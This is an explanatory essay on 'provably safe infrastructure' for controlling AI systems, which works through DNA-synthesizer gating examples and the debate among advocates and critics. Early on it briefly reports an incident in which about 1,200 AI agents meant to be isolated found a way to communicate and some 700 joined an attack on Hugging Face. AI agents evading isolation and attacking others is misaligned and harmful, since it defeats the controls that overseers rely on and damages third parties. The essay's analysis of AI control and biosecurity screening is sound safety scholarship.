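# Worked Examples of Provably Safe Infrastructure and the Criticism of Them

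## The proposal and how its examples are built

Provably safe infrastructure is a proposal in AI safety for limiting what powerful AI systems, and the people who use them, can do in the physical world. Machines that could do great harm, such as DNA synthesizers, AI chips and drones, would not act until a trusted component had checked a mathematical proof or a cryptographic approval showing that the action obeys a precisely written rule. The method comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and chip designs by deduction, whereas testing can only check a sample of cases. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, who founded the company Beneficial AI Research, set out the best-known version of the proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023), which they call a manifesto. Its subtitle is "the only path to controllable AGI", where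 AGI means artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Many of the paper's examples are only a clause or a few sentences long, and much of the later dispute is about what would have to be true for them to work.

### Why proof, and why hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro assume a worst case in which AI systems can hack, plan and persuade at least as well as the most skilled people, and some of these systems are malicious or work for someone who is. Testing is weak protection in this case because it cannot show that a system has no remaining faults. Training a model to decline harmful requests is also weak protection, because anyone who obtains a released model can alter it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had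 meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is evidence for the threat the advocates foresaw, but it does not show that their remedy would work.

No opponent, however clever, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that people should rely on safety properties that have proofs. They add, using Gödel's completeness theorem, that a property without a proof must have a violation that a capable AI could find.

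Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, which is the next step in the argument. A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are 2²ⁿ candidates of length 2n. A prover that can split the goal into two halves of length n has only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates to search, which for n = 20 means about two million instead of about a trillion. Finding a proof still requires a search, but checking one does not. A proof checker is a small program that goes through a proof and confirms that each step follows, by an allowed rule, from the axioms or earlier steps. The one that Tegmark and Omohundro point to, for a proof language called Metamath, takes 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. Tegmark (2023), in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, compared the two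 tasks to finding a needle in a haystack and confirming that it is a needle.

The proposal depends heavily on this asymmetry, which allows an untrusted AI system to write both a program and the proof that the program behaves well, as long as people wrote the checker. People have to understand the checker and the rule, but not the program or the proof.

In 2023, proofs were hard to produce. The best automatic prover in the paper proved 82.6% of the theorems in a Metamath collection, and building verified software of any size, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, had taken enormous labour. In a later talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that success rates in automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in one year. He also reported that AI systems could write code together with its proof in 82% of cases in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, compared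 with 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These figures are for programs. Most objections to the physical examples concern the rule and the description of the world that the proof uses, rather than the difficulty of producing proofs.

A proof does not by itself stop anyone from running an unproved program. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose building the restriction into the machine. Unlike a law, which relies on people's fear of the courts, their devices would be physically unable to run such a program.

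### From a request to an action

A formal specification is a rule written precisely enough for a machine to check whether a design or an action obeys it. A proof that a program meets its specification covers every case, including the weird ones that nobody thought of testing (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). In a toy example from Tegmark's 2023 talk, he and Ziming Liu trained a small neural network to add binary numbers and used an automated tool to extract the learned method as Python code. They then proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly, whether or not they were in the training data. Here the specification is just the definition of addition. The software that the advocates would allow to run follows the same pattern. They expect neural networks to discover methods and ordinary code, which a prover can analyze, to carry them out.

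Proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the late 1990s, is software delivered with a machine-checkable proof that it obeys a stated specification when run. Its early uses involved modest properties such as type safety (roughly, that a program never treats one kind of data as another). Tegmark and Omohundro use the term "provable contract" for a formal rule that secure hardware checks before it allows a physical action. They present it as a generalization of the "smart contracts" that execute automatically on blockchains. Provably compliant hardware is a physical device whose operation a provable contract governs. A provable meta-contract is a higher-level rule that sets how anyone may create or change a contract, for instance by a defined voting procedure.

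Together, these definitions imply roughly this sequence for an AI chip in a data centre. A customer submits a program with a proof attached. The chip, or a secure processor beside it, already holds the contract, which might restrict what the program can do, or where and until when it may run. The checker confirms that the last line of the proof is the statement that this exact program satisfies this exact specification, since a valid proof of some other statement would not establish this. It then checks each step of the proof. If any step fails, the program does not run, regardless of whether the customer is honest or how intelligent the program's author was. If every step passes, the chip runs the program, and the operating system can store the result so that the same code need not be checked again. An attacker who opens the case should find that the device has already erased its secret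 keys.

If the contract refers to facts outside the program, such as the date or the chip's location, the gate needs a clock or a position sensor and has to rely on its reading. A contract may also accept a cryptographic signature in place of a proof about the action. The gate then verifies that whoever holds a certain secret key approved this particular request. This is far easier to build, but the mathematics shows only that the approval is genuine. Whether the approved action is safe depends on the key holder's judgment, which may be excellent but is unproven.

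### The bioterrorism scenario

Tegmark and Omohundro take their fullest scenario from a survey of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organization. A terrorist group uses an AGI to design a pathogenic virus and to plan its manufacture. It hires a laboratory to synthesize the DNA and assemble the virus, spreads the virus over a populated area with AI-controlled drones, and afterwards uses AI on social media to promote its message. Provably safe infrastructure, they say, could stop such an attack at every stage, and they name six gates:

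1. AI systems for biochemical design produce no design that is not provably safe for humans.
2. Data-centre chips run no AI program without a safety certificate.
3. Chip factories sell no AI chips without provable safety checks.
4. DNA synthesis machines do not operate without a proof of safety.
5. Drone control systems let no drone fly without a proof of safety.
6. Armies of persuasive bots cannot manipulate the media, because taking part requires proof of humanness.

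The wording is nearly uniform, but what someone would have to prove differs greatly. A rule about which programs a chip accepts concerns code and circuits, where formal methods have a track record. A proof that a molecule is safe for humans concerns what happens inside a human body. For the drone, it is not even obvious which property would help, since a drone that provably never hits anything can still carry a virus. Proof of humanness concerns who is behind an account. In this scenario it applies only after the release, when it can limit the propaganda but not the infections.

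The layering is a strength of the proposal, because the attackers need a design, a synthesized genome and a means of dispersal, and a gate that holds at any one of those points would stop them. But a gate restricts only the machines that contain it, so attackers could use a laboratory with an older synthesizer that lacks one. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this, and for AI chips they call for global industry standards and a legal duty on every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware. They would begin with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move to the chips that run AGI, the factories that make those chips and the factories' supply chains.

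### World model, specification and verifier

A gate that refuses harmful actions needs some account of which actions lead to harm. The 2023 paper asserts that physical and social systems can be modeled formally and precisely, but leaves most of the work of building those models as open research problems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, makes that account a separate component. It describes a wider family of approaches, called guaranteed safe AI, that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model,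 or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

"Relative to" is the important phrase. The definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. Where feasible, the model should do this by over-approximation, which means including every behaviour the real system can show and usually some that it cannot. For example, a robot's model might allow a nearby person to step in any direction at any speed up to a sprint. A proof that holds for all those movements also holds for the one the person actually makes, so no one needs to predict it. The drawback is that the robot will refuse some movements that would have been safe.

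Dalrymple and colleagues offer a small calculation for cases where the model may be wrong. If the chance that the model errs is at most ε at each step, then a system with a flawless proof over n steps should satisfy its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37%, even though the proof is still valid.

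They also grade each part by how much safety it would give if it worked. The scale for world models runs from having no model, through learned black-box simulators, to models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law. The scale for specifications runs from the verdicts of human judges, through hand-written rules for limited properties, to a complete encoding of everything people might want. The worked examples sit at very different points on these scales, and their positions are not always stated.

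### The dispute, and three questions

Among the advocates, Omohundro is the most persistent public defender of the original idea. In *Regulating AGI* he proposes provable contracts as a replacement for liability law, which he expects AGI to make obsolete. Tegmark has gone further on policy, arguing in his 2023 talk that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal. Ben Goldhaber, of the research organization FAR AI, wrote *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), a list of practical projects, with Omohundro. Goldhaber and Nora Ammann, of the research group Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems, are both co-authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

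The two critics who matter most for the examples are Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody should expect strong proofs about AI in the physical world any time soon. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool for testing Python programs with about a million users. In a comment under Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, he declared "strong support" for the agenda as one part of a varied portfolio. He added that he had declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* because he found it uncritically enthusiastic about formal verification and too dismissive of other methods.

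His main complaint, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, is that using a world model moves the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answered this kind of objection by arguing that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, and because explicit assumptions are easier to attack and repair than tacit ones, the reply works well against anyone who proposes testing alone. It gives less support to the word "guaranteed", since an explicit assumption can still be false.

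Dickson's example of the gap is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of certain faults of its own. The tool did not cover the parachute, the terrain or a defective transistor, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software. People who work on formal methods say much the same. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) says that proofs give assurance that an implementation matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the world.

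The advocates' own claims have moved in this direction. In 2023 Tegmark spoke of harm that the laws of physics rule out. A year later, one of Goldhaber and Omohundro's projects was to show that an adversary "with a specified set of capabilities" cannot push a system into a specified unsafe state. Those capabilities define the adversary class, and the proof does not cover attackers outside it. This claim is narrower than the manifesto's and a much better candidate for proof.

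Three questions separate the strong examples from the weak ones:

- What exactly does the proof establish?
- About which model of the device, its surroundings and its attackers?
- Which judgment did people have to make before anyone could write the specification?

The last of these does not go away as provers improve. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay in favour of formal methods, leaves the long mechanical part of an argument to the machine but has people decide whether the question was the right one. That is hard to decide with a word like "harm". As Dalrymple and colleagues concede, the word is vague in borderline cases, and an easily measured stand-in may stop matching it once a capable system optimizes for the stand-in. Tegmark and Omohundro respond by starting with properties that are easy to specify.

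One of their easy cases is a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials. The proof would establish that no input to the login program opens a session unless the credentials match those on file. The model is a program running on a processor that behaves as documented. That behavior is a physical assumption, which the proof uses but cannot establish. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. The prior judgment is deciding what "valid" means. If it means that the password matches, then a thief who talked an employee out of the password has valid credentials, and letting him in is consistent with the proof.

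## A DNA synthesizer that asks for proof that a sequence is harmless

A DNA synthesizer takes a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T from the user and builds the DNA molecule by joining the matching chemical units one after another. Two of the six gates in Tegmark and Omohundro's bioterrorism scenario are relevant to it. One lets design software release only what is "provably safe for humans", and the other stops synthesis machines from running "without a proof of safety". The paper doesn't define "safety" for the machines, and critics have generally applied the phrase "provably safe for humans" to them too.

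Dalrymple and colleagues give a more detailed worked example on the screening and synthesis of DNA, RNA and proteins. Their specification requires the system to reject sequences that someone could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that damage health, and to accept sequences that could benefit health. The world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease. An AI "bioengineering agent" then verifies whether a given sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a "conservatively specified bound". On this strong reading of the DNA example, the system accepts or rejects a sequence based on its consequences.

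### What the proof would have to say

Suppose a customer submits a sequence s. An absolute proof of harmlessness would establish something like this:

For every use u and every human body b, M(s, u, b) contains no harm.

M is the world model, and M(s, u, b) is its prediction of what happens over time when the body b is exposed to whatever the use u of the sequence s produces. The weaker version is that the probability of harm given the sequence is at most δ, written P(harm | s) ≤ δ.

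People have to define most of these symbols before a prover can start. The set of bodies must include infants and transplant patients on immune-suppressing drugs, since a virus that is mild for most people may kill them. "Harm" needs a threshold that determines whether a common cold counts. Someone also has to choose δ, and under the definition of guaranteed safe AI, such risk criteria should ideally come from collective deliberation.

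The set of uses is harder to handle, and the worked example leaves a gap here. Its world model covers molecules and disease, but the risk of harmful applications also depends on what customers intend. One repair, which Dalrymple and colleagues recommend for human behaviour generally, is to leave the customer's choices open and require the proof to hold for all of them. The model then doesn't need to represent intentions, but the system would reject many useful sequences. For example, a vaccine maker can use the gene for a virus's surface protein, but so can someone assembling the virus. The specification requires the system to accept the gene because of the first customer and reject it because of the second. Better knowledge of biology would not resolve this conflict, because it turns on a judgment about who may have which sequences, and that judgment has not been formalized.

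The gate blocks any sequence that nobody can prove harmless. A synthesizer with this rule installed today would be very safe, but as far as anyone knows it would make nothing, so it would fail the half of the specification about beneficial sequences.

### Simulating a body

The DNA synthesizer is Dickson's main example in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. He first notes that a sequence can do harm in many ways. It might encode the genome of a new virus, or someone might insert it into the DNA of a human cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He then considers only whether a virus with a given genome would harm people. He argues that predicting this precisely would require a complete physical simulation of the virus and a human body over several years.

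To show how far off that is, he cites a 2022 simulation from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. It simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of about two billion atoms. The cell was a "minimal" bacterium, whose genome other scientists had cut down to little more than it needs to live. A person has some 36 trillion cells, which are larger and more complicated and interact with one another and with the outside world.

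Dickson's 2022 figure is now out of date, but his conclusion about whole-body simulation stands. In 2026 Luthey-Schulten and colleagues published in *Cell* a simulation of a minimal bacterium's entire 105-minute life cycle, from the copying of its DNA to its division. Their model tracks genes, RNA, proteins and chemical reactions in three-dimensional space, which is still much less detailed than tracking atoms. Each run takes about six days on several graphics processors, roughly 82 times as long as the real life cycle. At that rate, simulating 36 trillion such cells for one year would take the same equipment about three quadrillion years. The simulation would also treat every human cell, which has about 20,000 genes, as a bacterium with fewer than 500, and would leave out everything that passes between cells.

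His weaker step is the claim that simulation is the only way. Omohundro pointed out in the comments that mathematicians often prove things about a system without computing its path. His example is the harmonic oscillator, a mass on a spring that obeys m·d²x/dt² = −kx. Its energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx², never changes, because its rate of change is v(−kx) + kxv = 0. This proves that the displacement will not exceed √(2E/k) at any future time, which no simulation could do.

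For DNA, the equivalent would be an easily checked feature that every harmful sequence has and many useful ones lack. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss such conditions, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety. But the oscillator has a conserved quantity because its equation is simple and complete, and nobody has found anything comparable that separates harmless genomes from harmful ones. Omohundro's reply shows that Dickson has not proved his impossibility claim, but it does not supply a method for proving that a sequence is harmless.

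Omohundro also objects to Dickson's remark that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Following the physicist Sean Carroll, he says that known physics already covers everything in ordinary human experience. Another commenter answered that a person who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen water freeze, could not predict the forms of ice that appear under pressure. Scientists find workable approximations by looking at the phenomenon itself, and different problems need different approximations. Both commenters can be right, because complete fundamental laws would guarantee that a sequence has determinate effects in a given body, but someone would still have to work out those effects for the synthesizer.

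Dalrymple and colleagues' general answer to worries about complexity is that the scenarios that alarm people most involve AI systems reliably carrying out complicated plans, so if AI becomes that dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. This argument works better for a machine takeover than for DNA. The synthesizer has to check every sequence submitted, but an attacker who needs only one harmful sequence can copy a known pathogen from a database. That takes no prediction, because the pathogen is already known to cause disease.

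### Missing data and unknown biology

Even a perfect model would need a starting state. Dickson quotes a footnote in which Dalrymple and colleagues concede that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that cannot be derived from physics alone. They propose inferring these facts from observation and being conservative about what remains uncertain. Dickson complains that this is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a model, and deserves more than a footnote.

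His example is a brain map that scientists at Google completed in 2024. It covers one cubic millimetre, about a millionth of a brain, and contains roughly 57,000 cells and 150 million connections. The map takes up 1,400 terabytes, and at the same density a whole brain would need about 1.4 billion. Software drew the map and makes mistakes, and people had corrected only a few hundred of the cells. Viren Jain, one of the scientists, thought a complete map was unlikely in the next few decades.

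The brain-mapping example fits Dickson's wider argument better than it fits DNA synthesis. He also discusses chatbots that spread misinformation, which does harm by affecting people's minds. But a doctor can know that a virus destroys lung tissue without a wiring diagram of the patient's brain. For a pathogen, the more relevant gaps in knowledge are in immune history, cell chemistry and how these vary between people, and a map of preserved tissue records little of that. A proof would not need the exact state of any one body if its model covered the whole range of possible bodies, but someone would still have to know that range.

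In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds describes the proposal as a demand that synthesis machines verify that their DNA is safe for humans, and says, figuratively, that this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He points out that biologists cannot say what all the DNA in humans does. He estimates that about 40% of the RNA is unknown, and notes that researchers recently found some in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles for no known purpose. He adds that the proof would have to include quantum chemistry.

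His point about unknown biology is a stronger objection than the size of the computation. Faster computers help when a model is too large to run, but a model cannot include a molecule nobody has found. Over-approximation could in principle cover the gap by allowing the unknown RNA to react with the new sequence in any way. But the model would then contain a harmful reaction for almost every sequence, so the gate would again refuse almost everything.

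The same gap weakens Tegmark and Omohundro's inference from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a property can't be proved, there must be a case that violates it. The inference is reasonable for a computer with a finite number of states and a full description. But axioms about the human body would leave out whatever biologists have not discovered. A sequence might then be harmless to every actual person without being provably harmless, because the axioms would also allow an imaginary body that it makes ill.

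### What AI models of biology add

Dickson expects AI to speed up the search for proofs much more than the modelling that has to come first. He argues that experts have put millions of hours into biology and its neighbouring sciences, so adding AI systems that only match human experts may not transform the field. He probably underrates what a thousandfold increase in expert labour would do. But some of the missing knowledge has to come from experiments on living tissue, which take time however many experts there are.

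Learned models of DNA have improved quickly. Atlas Daily's *Scientists Build Evo 2 AI That Designs DNA From Scratch* (2026) reports that Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute and the chip company NVIDIA, was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. According to the article, it can generate genomes as complex as those of bacteria and predicts disease-causing mutations with 90% accuracy. A news summary is weak evidence for the accuracy figure, and judging a mutation in a person's genome is a different task from judging a new virus. The larger problem is that the model gives a prediction without an argument for it, so a proof checker would have no steps to check. An attacker could also keep altering a sequence until the model misclassified it as harmless. If a screening model missed 10% of harmful sequences and its errors were independent, an attacker with 20 different harmful designs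 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one through.

Laboratory tests can correct such predictions. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the United States' main scientific advisory body, finds that researchers still need them to establish whether an AI-designed protein or molecule works as intended. But the synthesizer has to decide before the molecule is made, and nobody can test the molecule until it exists. Experiments on related sequences can still inform the model.

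### Harm in somebody else's system

A commenter under Dickson's essay, an enthusiast for proof-carrying code, raised an objection that would remain even if biology were simple. A program can come with a proof about the program itself, such as that it never writes outside its allotted memory or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. With more effort, the proof might cover the program's entire intended behaviour.

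The commenter then asks for a proof that the program will never send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an undiscovered bug in a database server running MySQL 5.1.32 somewhere on the internet. The bug is in the server's code, and the program's proof does not include that code or the code of the countless other systems the program might reach. Forbidding the program to affect anything would avoid the problem but make the program useless. The problem is worse for human biology, since a server's behaviour can at least be reproduced exactly, including its bugs.

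The commenter calls this proving a negative in the worst possible way, which is slightly off, because programmers routinely prove negatives, such as that a program never writes outside its memory. The rules of the programming language define every violation that proof has to rule out, whereas a proof that a program won't harm others has to account for the weaknesses of every system the program might touch.

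In software, this problem can be avoided by securing the system that receives the program's output. If a database's makers prove that no request can break it, the program's author no longer has to prove anything about the database. Much of what Omohundro wants is of this kind, since he describes his aim as making infrastructure safe against AI attacks. With DNA, however, the system to secure is the human body. Vaccines strengthen it against particular diseases, but nobody can replace it with a version proven safe against every sequence.

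### Certainty or a bound on risk

Dickson accused the advocates of wanting failure rates of zero, and Agustín Martínez Suñe replied that this misdescribes guaranteed safe AI. The specification can include probabilities, so the goal may be a known limit on the chance of failure. The verifier also doesn't have to produce a formal proof. A procedure that computes the limit and converges on the right answer at a known rate would count.

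The text supports him. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and say that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. At level 8, the verifier can report how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered. Level 9 gives an upper limit on the probability of failure that is certain to hold relative to the world model, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Dickson answers that even level 0 technically counts as guaranteed safe. This is wrong because the paper's definition requires a quantitative guarantee, which level 0 does not offer.

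Dickson has a stronger case against the 2023 manifesto, whose main text describes things an AI provably cannot do. Probability appears only towards the end, among the open research problems, where Tegmark and Omohundro ask for proofs that undesirable outcomes "have probabilities below specified limits". Dickson's main reply, though, is that a synthesizer yielding a bioweapon even 1% of the time is of little practical interest, because one failure may be a catastrophe and people will be trying to cause it.

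Whether he is right depends on what the 1% measures. If each harmful order has an independent 1% chance of slipping through, an attacker who places 100 orders has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. With 300 orders the chance is about 95%, so such a check would do little more than delay a determined group.

If the proof rules out all harm when the world model is correct, and the model has a 1% chance of being wrong, then even a million orders leave the total risk at or below 1%, because repeated orders don't help the attacker when the model is correct. This would be much safer than a machine that makes any sequence typed into it. The bound could also be far stricter than 1%. If a million orders a year each carried a risk of at most one in a billion, the yearly risk would be at most about 0.1%. Dickson's objection therefore holds for a gate that lets harmful orders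 through at random, but not for probability bounds in general.

A useful bound has to hold for each sequence, as the worked example specifies, including sequences designed to exploit the world model's errors. Attackers choose their sequences, so an average over ordinary customers would be a poor guide to the risk they pose. Dalrymple and colleagues rely on the same consideration when they argue that testing is inadequate against adversaries, so they have to take it seriously here. More computing would not correct errors in the world model, because a verifier that converges will converge on the model's answer even if that answer is wrong.

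Dickson also suspects that a guarantee with only 50% confidence would need almost as much modelling as one close to 100%, since either would take extremely detailed simulations. He offers this as a sketch and invites counterexamples. One counterexample is the primer, a piece of DNA about 20 letters long that laboratories routinely order to start a copying reaction. Three letters specify one building block of a protein, so 20 letters can encode at most six building blocks, far too few for a virus. A biologist can therefore be nearly certain, without simulating a human body, that a primer will not infect anyone. Somebody could still join many short pieces into a long one, but that risk depends on the customer.

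His suspicion looks much more plausible for a long, unfamiliar sequence from a skilled adversary. The sequence's size no longer rules out any kind of harm, and the good record of ordinary orders is irrelevant. A guaranteed limit on the probability of harm must then account for every mechanism of harm, whether the limit is 50% or one in a billion. So the difficulty of proving a limit varies greatly between sequences, and it is greatest for those where biosecurity screening matters most.

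Martínez Suñe added that an ambitious goal helps researchers measure progress even if its strongest form proves unattainable. Dickson agreed, but he expects the attainable levels to look much like existing safety methods.

### Did anyone propose this?

Another commenter called Dickson's essay a straw man. The commenter found its criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims fairly reasonable, though uncharitable, but said it then treats Dalrymple and colleagues as if they had proposed the same thing. The commenter said that simulating entire bodies for years would work, but that the actual proposal was to check narrower questions about whether someone is using a synthesizer to make something harmful. As evidence, the commenter cited the 2024 paper's mention of DNA synthesizers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens".

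The paper lists such machines among the "low-hanging fruit" that need no complex specification or world model, a point Dickson's essay ignores. A rule about certain pathogens could be a list, and a sequence can be compared with a list without predicting what it would do to people. Dickson also introduced the whole-body simulation, which neither paper asks for.

But the demand Dickson attacked does appear in two of the advocates' own texts. The worked example, in the same 2024 paper, requires a verified limit on the risk of harmful applications, with a world model linking molecular structure to disease. A list of "certain pathogens" would not meet that requirement, because it would omit new viruses. The manifesto's "provably safe for humans" is broader still, and so is its promise to owners who want an AGI that "never invents bioweapons". The papers contain both a modest proposal and a very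 strong one, without specifying which of them "provably safe" refers to. Dickson attacked the strong one, but he was wrong to write as though it were the only one.

Omohundro's replies nearly settle the matter. He says critics have the implication backwards. He claims that if a system guarantees a safety property, a proof of it exists and is worth writing down. This conditional claim could be true even if nobody ever proves a sequence harmless, and it doesn't imply that formal methods can find the rules for any safety property a person might want. He agrees that AI cannot yet tell whether a DNA sequence is harmful, and counts that task among the "magical" ones that critics mistake for his near-term aim. He first wants a synthesizer to check that an authorized body has signed the sequence, which leaves people to judge whether it is harmful.

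## A DNA synthesizer that makes only approved sequences

Omohundro described his narrower version of the DNA example again in a reply to the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He wrote that he and Tegmark had assumed an allowlist of sequences, which a biosafety board might choose, and had not proposed an automatic system for working out which sequences are safe for humans. The technical problem is then to stop anyone, especially a rogue AI system, from getting a synthesizer to make anything else. The signatures he suggested to Dickson are one way to do that.

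He wants DNA synthesizers to be controlled at least as strictly as biohazard laboratories, where a committee already has to approve work that might accidentally harm people. He says anyone can buy a synthesizer for a few thousand dollars and use it to make whatever they like.

### From submission to synthesis

Omohundro doesn't spell out a protocol, but a working version would need roughly these steps:

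1. **Submission.** A researcher sends the board a sequence s, the name of the laboratory, the machine that will make the DNA and the purpose.
2. **Human review.** The board decides whether this laboratory may have this sequence. Its members can consult databases, prediction software or colleagues, and nobody has to prove anything.
3. **Signature.** If the board approves, it writes a message m containing the sequence and any conditions, such as the machine's serial number, a quantity and an expiry date. It then uses its secret key to compute a signature σ for that message.
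4. **Check.** The synthesizer holds the board's public key, pk, which can verify signatures but cannot create them. It computes Verify(pk, m, σ) and compares the conditions with its own serial number, counter and clock.
5. **Synthesis.** If every check succeeds, the machine makes s. Otherwise it stops.

The conditions are needed because anyone can copy a signature as easily as any other file. Without them, an approval that a vaccine laboratory obtained for its own use would work indefinitely in any synthesizer.

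With signatures, each machine stores one short key, and each order includes its signed approval. Storing a list of approved sequences in each machine would also work, but every machine would need an update whenever the board approved a new sequence.

### What the signature theorem covers

The theorem that this design could support is simple to write down:

For every possible series of inputs, the machine starts to synthesize a sequence s only if it has already received a message m that names s and a signature σ for which Verify(pk, m, σ) is true.

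To prove that the control software allows only approved sequences, a programmer would establish two ordinary facts about a small program. The first is that every path to the instruction that starts the chemistry passes through a successful check. The second is that nothing can change the stored sequence between the check and the start. Otherwise an attacker could submit an approved sequence, wait for the machine to accept it and then swap in another.

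The theorem does not refer to human bodies, diseases or uses of the DNA, so proving it does not require the simulation that Dickson thought necessary. For the same reason, the theorem does not establish whether the board was right to approve a sequence. If the board signs the genome of a dangerous virus because a reviewer misread the file, the machine makes the DNA and the theorem still holds.

The inference from "the signature is valid" to "the board signed" relies on signatures being hard to forge, not on the impossibility of proving a false theorem. A practical signature scheme is secure only if some mathematical problem is too hard to solve in a reasonable time, and nobody has proved this for any of the problems in use. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind several common schemes, so cryptographers have designed replacements. If an AI system discovered a fast method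 for solving the rest, its forgeries would pass the check, even though the theorem about the software would remain true.

A commenter under Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, who had worked on provable security in cryptography, wrote that even after decades of practice, researchers in that field still publish security proofs that contain mistakes or use a definition of "secure" that misses a real attack. This is a reason to be cautious about the word "provably", but it hardly favours a synthesizer that accepts unsigned sequences, because signatures have a much better record than predictions about what a new genome will do.

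The theorem also covers only the commands that the control software issues. It assumes that nobody can control the chemistry directly or replace the board's public key, which tamper-sensing hardware has to prevent. It also assumes that the chemistry carries out the commands correctly, but synthesis makes occasional mistakes, so some molecules in the tube will differ from the signed sequence by a letter or two.

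### How much a list can hold

Each position in a DNA sequence can hold one of four letters, so there are 4²⁰⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, sequences of 200 letters. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If a board approved one sequence for every atom, it would cover less than one part in 10⁴⁰ of the possibilities. Most genes are considerably longer than 200 letters.

Nearly all of those sequences are useless, so the fraction alone is a weak objection. A stronger one is that research consists largely of making sequences that nobody has made before. A biologist who wants to know what each letter of an approved 200-letter sequence does might change them one at a time, which gives 600 variants (three alternatives at each of 200 positions). Changing exactly two letters gives another 179,100. Approving the original sequence does not approve any of these variants.

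Some new designs have no approved original. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study, published in *Science* in August 2026, in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. The viruses infect bacteria, and the work could help develop new treatments, but an allowlist drawn up beforehand would have excluded all 16.

Human review could also become the slowest part of a project. According to the same article, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds. If a project tested that many new DNA sequences instead, and each ruling took ten minutes, the rulings would take one reviewer 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work.

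To remedy this, the board could sign families of sequences. One signature might cover a particular gene with any letter at ten named positions, which is 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, sequences. The theorem barely changes, since the machine now checks that the sequence belongs to a signed family. The board's task changes more, because nobody will have looked at most of the million members and the board has to be confident that even the worst of them is safe. That requires predicting what unfamiliar sequences do, which the allowlist was supposed to avoid. The predictions may be quite easy for small changes to a well-understood gene, but they get harder as the family gets broader.

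### Kevin Esvelt's laboratory

In his comment on the agenda in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds asked what a world model and a safety specification could look like for a biology laboratory. He told readers to try to block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who works on biosecurity and helped develop gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would allow.

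A first rule might forbid every sequence from a list of dangerous pathogens. This would block defensive research, which often needs pieces of the pathogen it defends against, and it would miss gene drives, which need not contain any pathogen sequences. A second rule might forbid any organism that could spread in the wild and alter an ecosystem. That would block gene drives, including one meant to stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria. Whether releasing such a mosquito would be unsafe depends on the local ecology and on whether the people who live there have agreed to it, which is not a biological fact.

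Testing the safeguards also causes trouble, because checking whether a supplier would notice a dangerous order requires placing one that looks dangerous. No rule based only on the sequence can distinguish the test from an attack, since the two sequences may be identical.

The board can tell them apart when deciding what to sign, because it knows who is asking and why. Omohundro therefore has a sort of answer to Hatfield-Dodds's exercise. His specification allows Esvelt's approved sequences and blocks an outsider's unapproved ones, and a programmer could write it this week. But the specification leaves out the word "unsafe", so the board still has to do the exercise itself, case by case and without a formula.

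His larger point was that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people and institutions around the machine, and a synthesizer is only one piece of laboratory equipment. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University similarly says in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, that many ways to modify DNA do not require synthesizing it from scratch. Even perfect control of the synthesizer would not restrict those methods.

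### Who signs, and who corrects the mistakes

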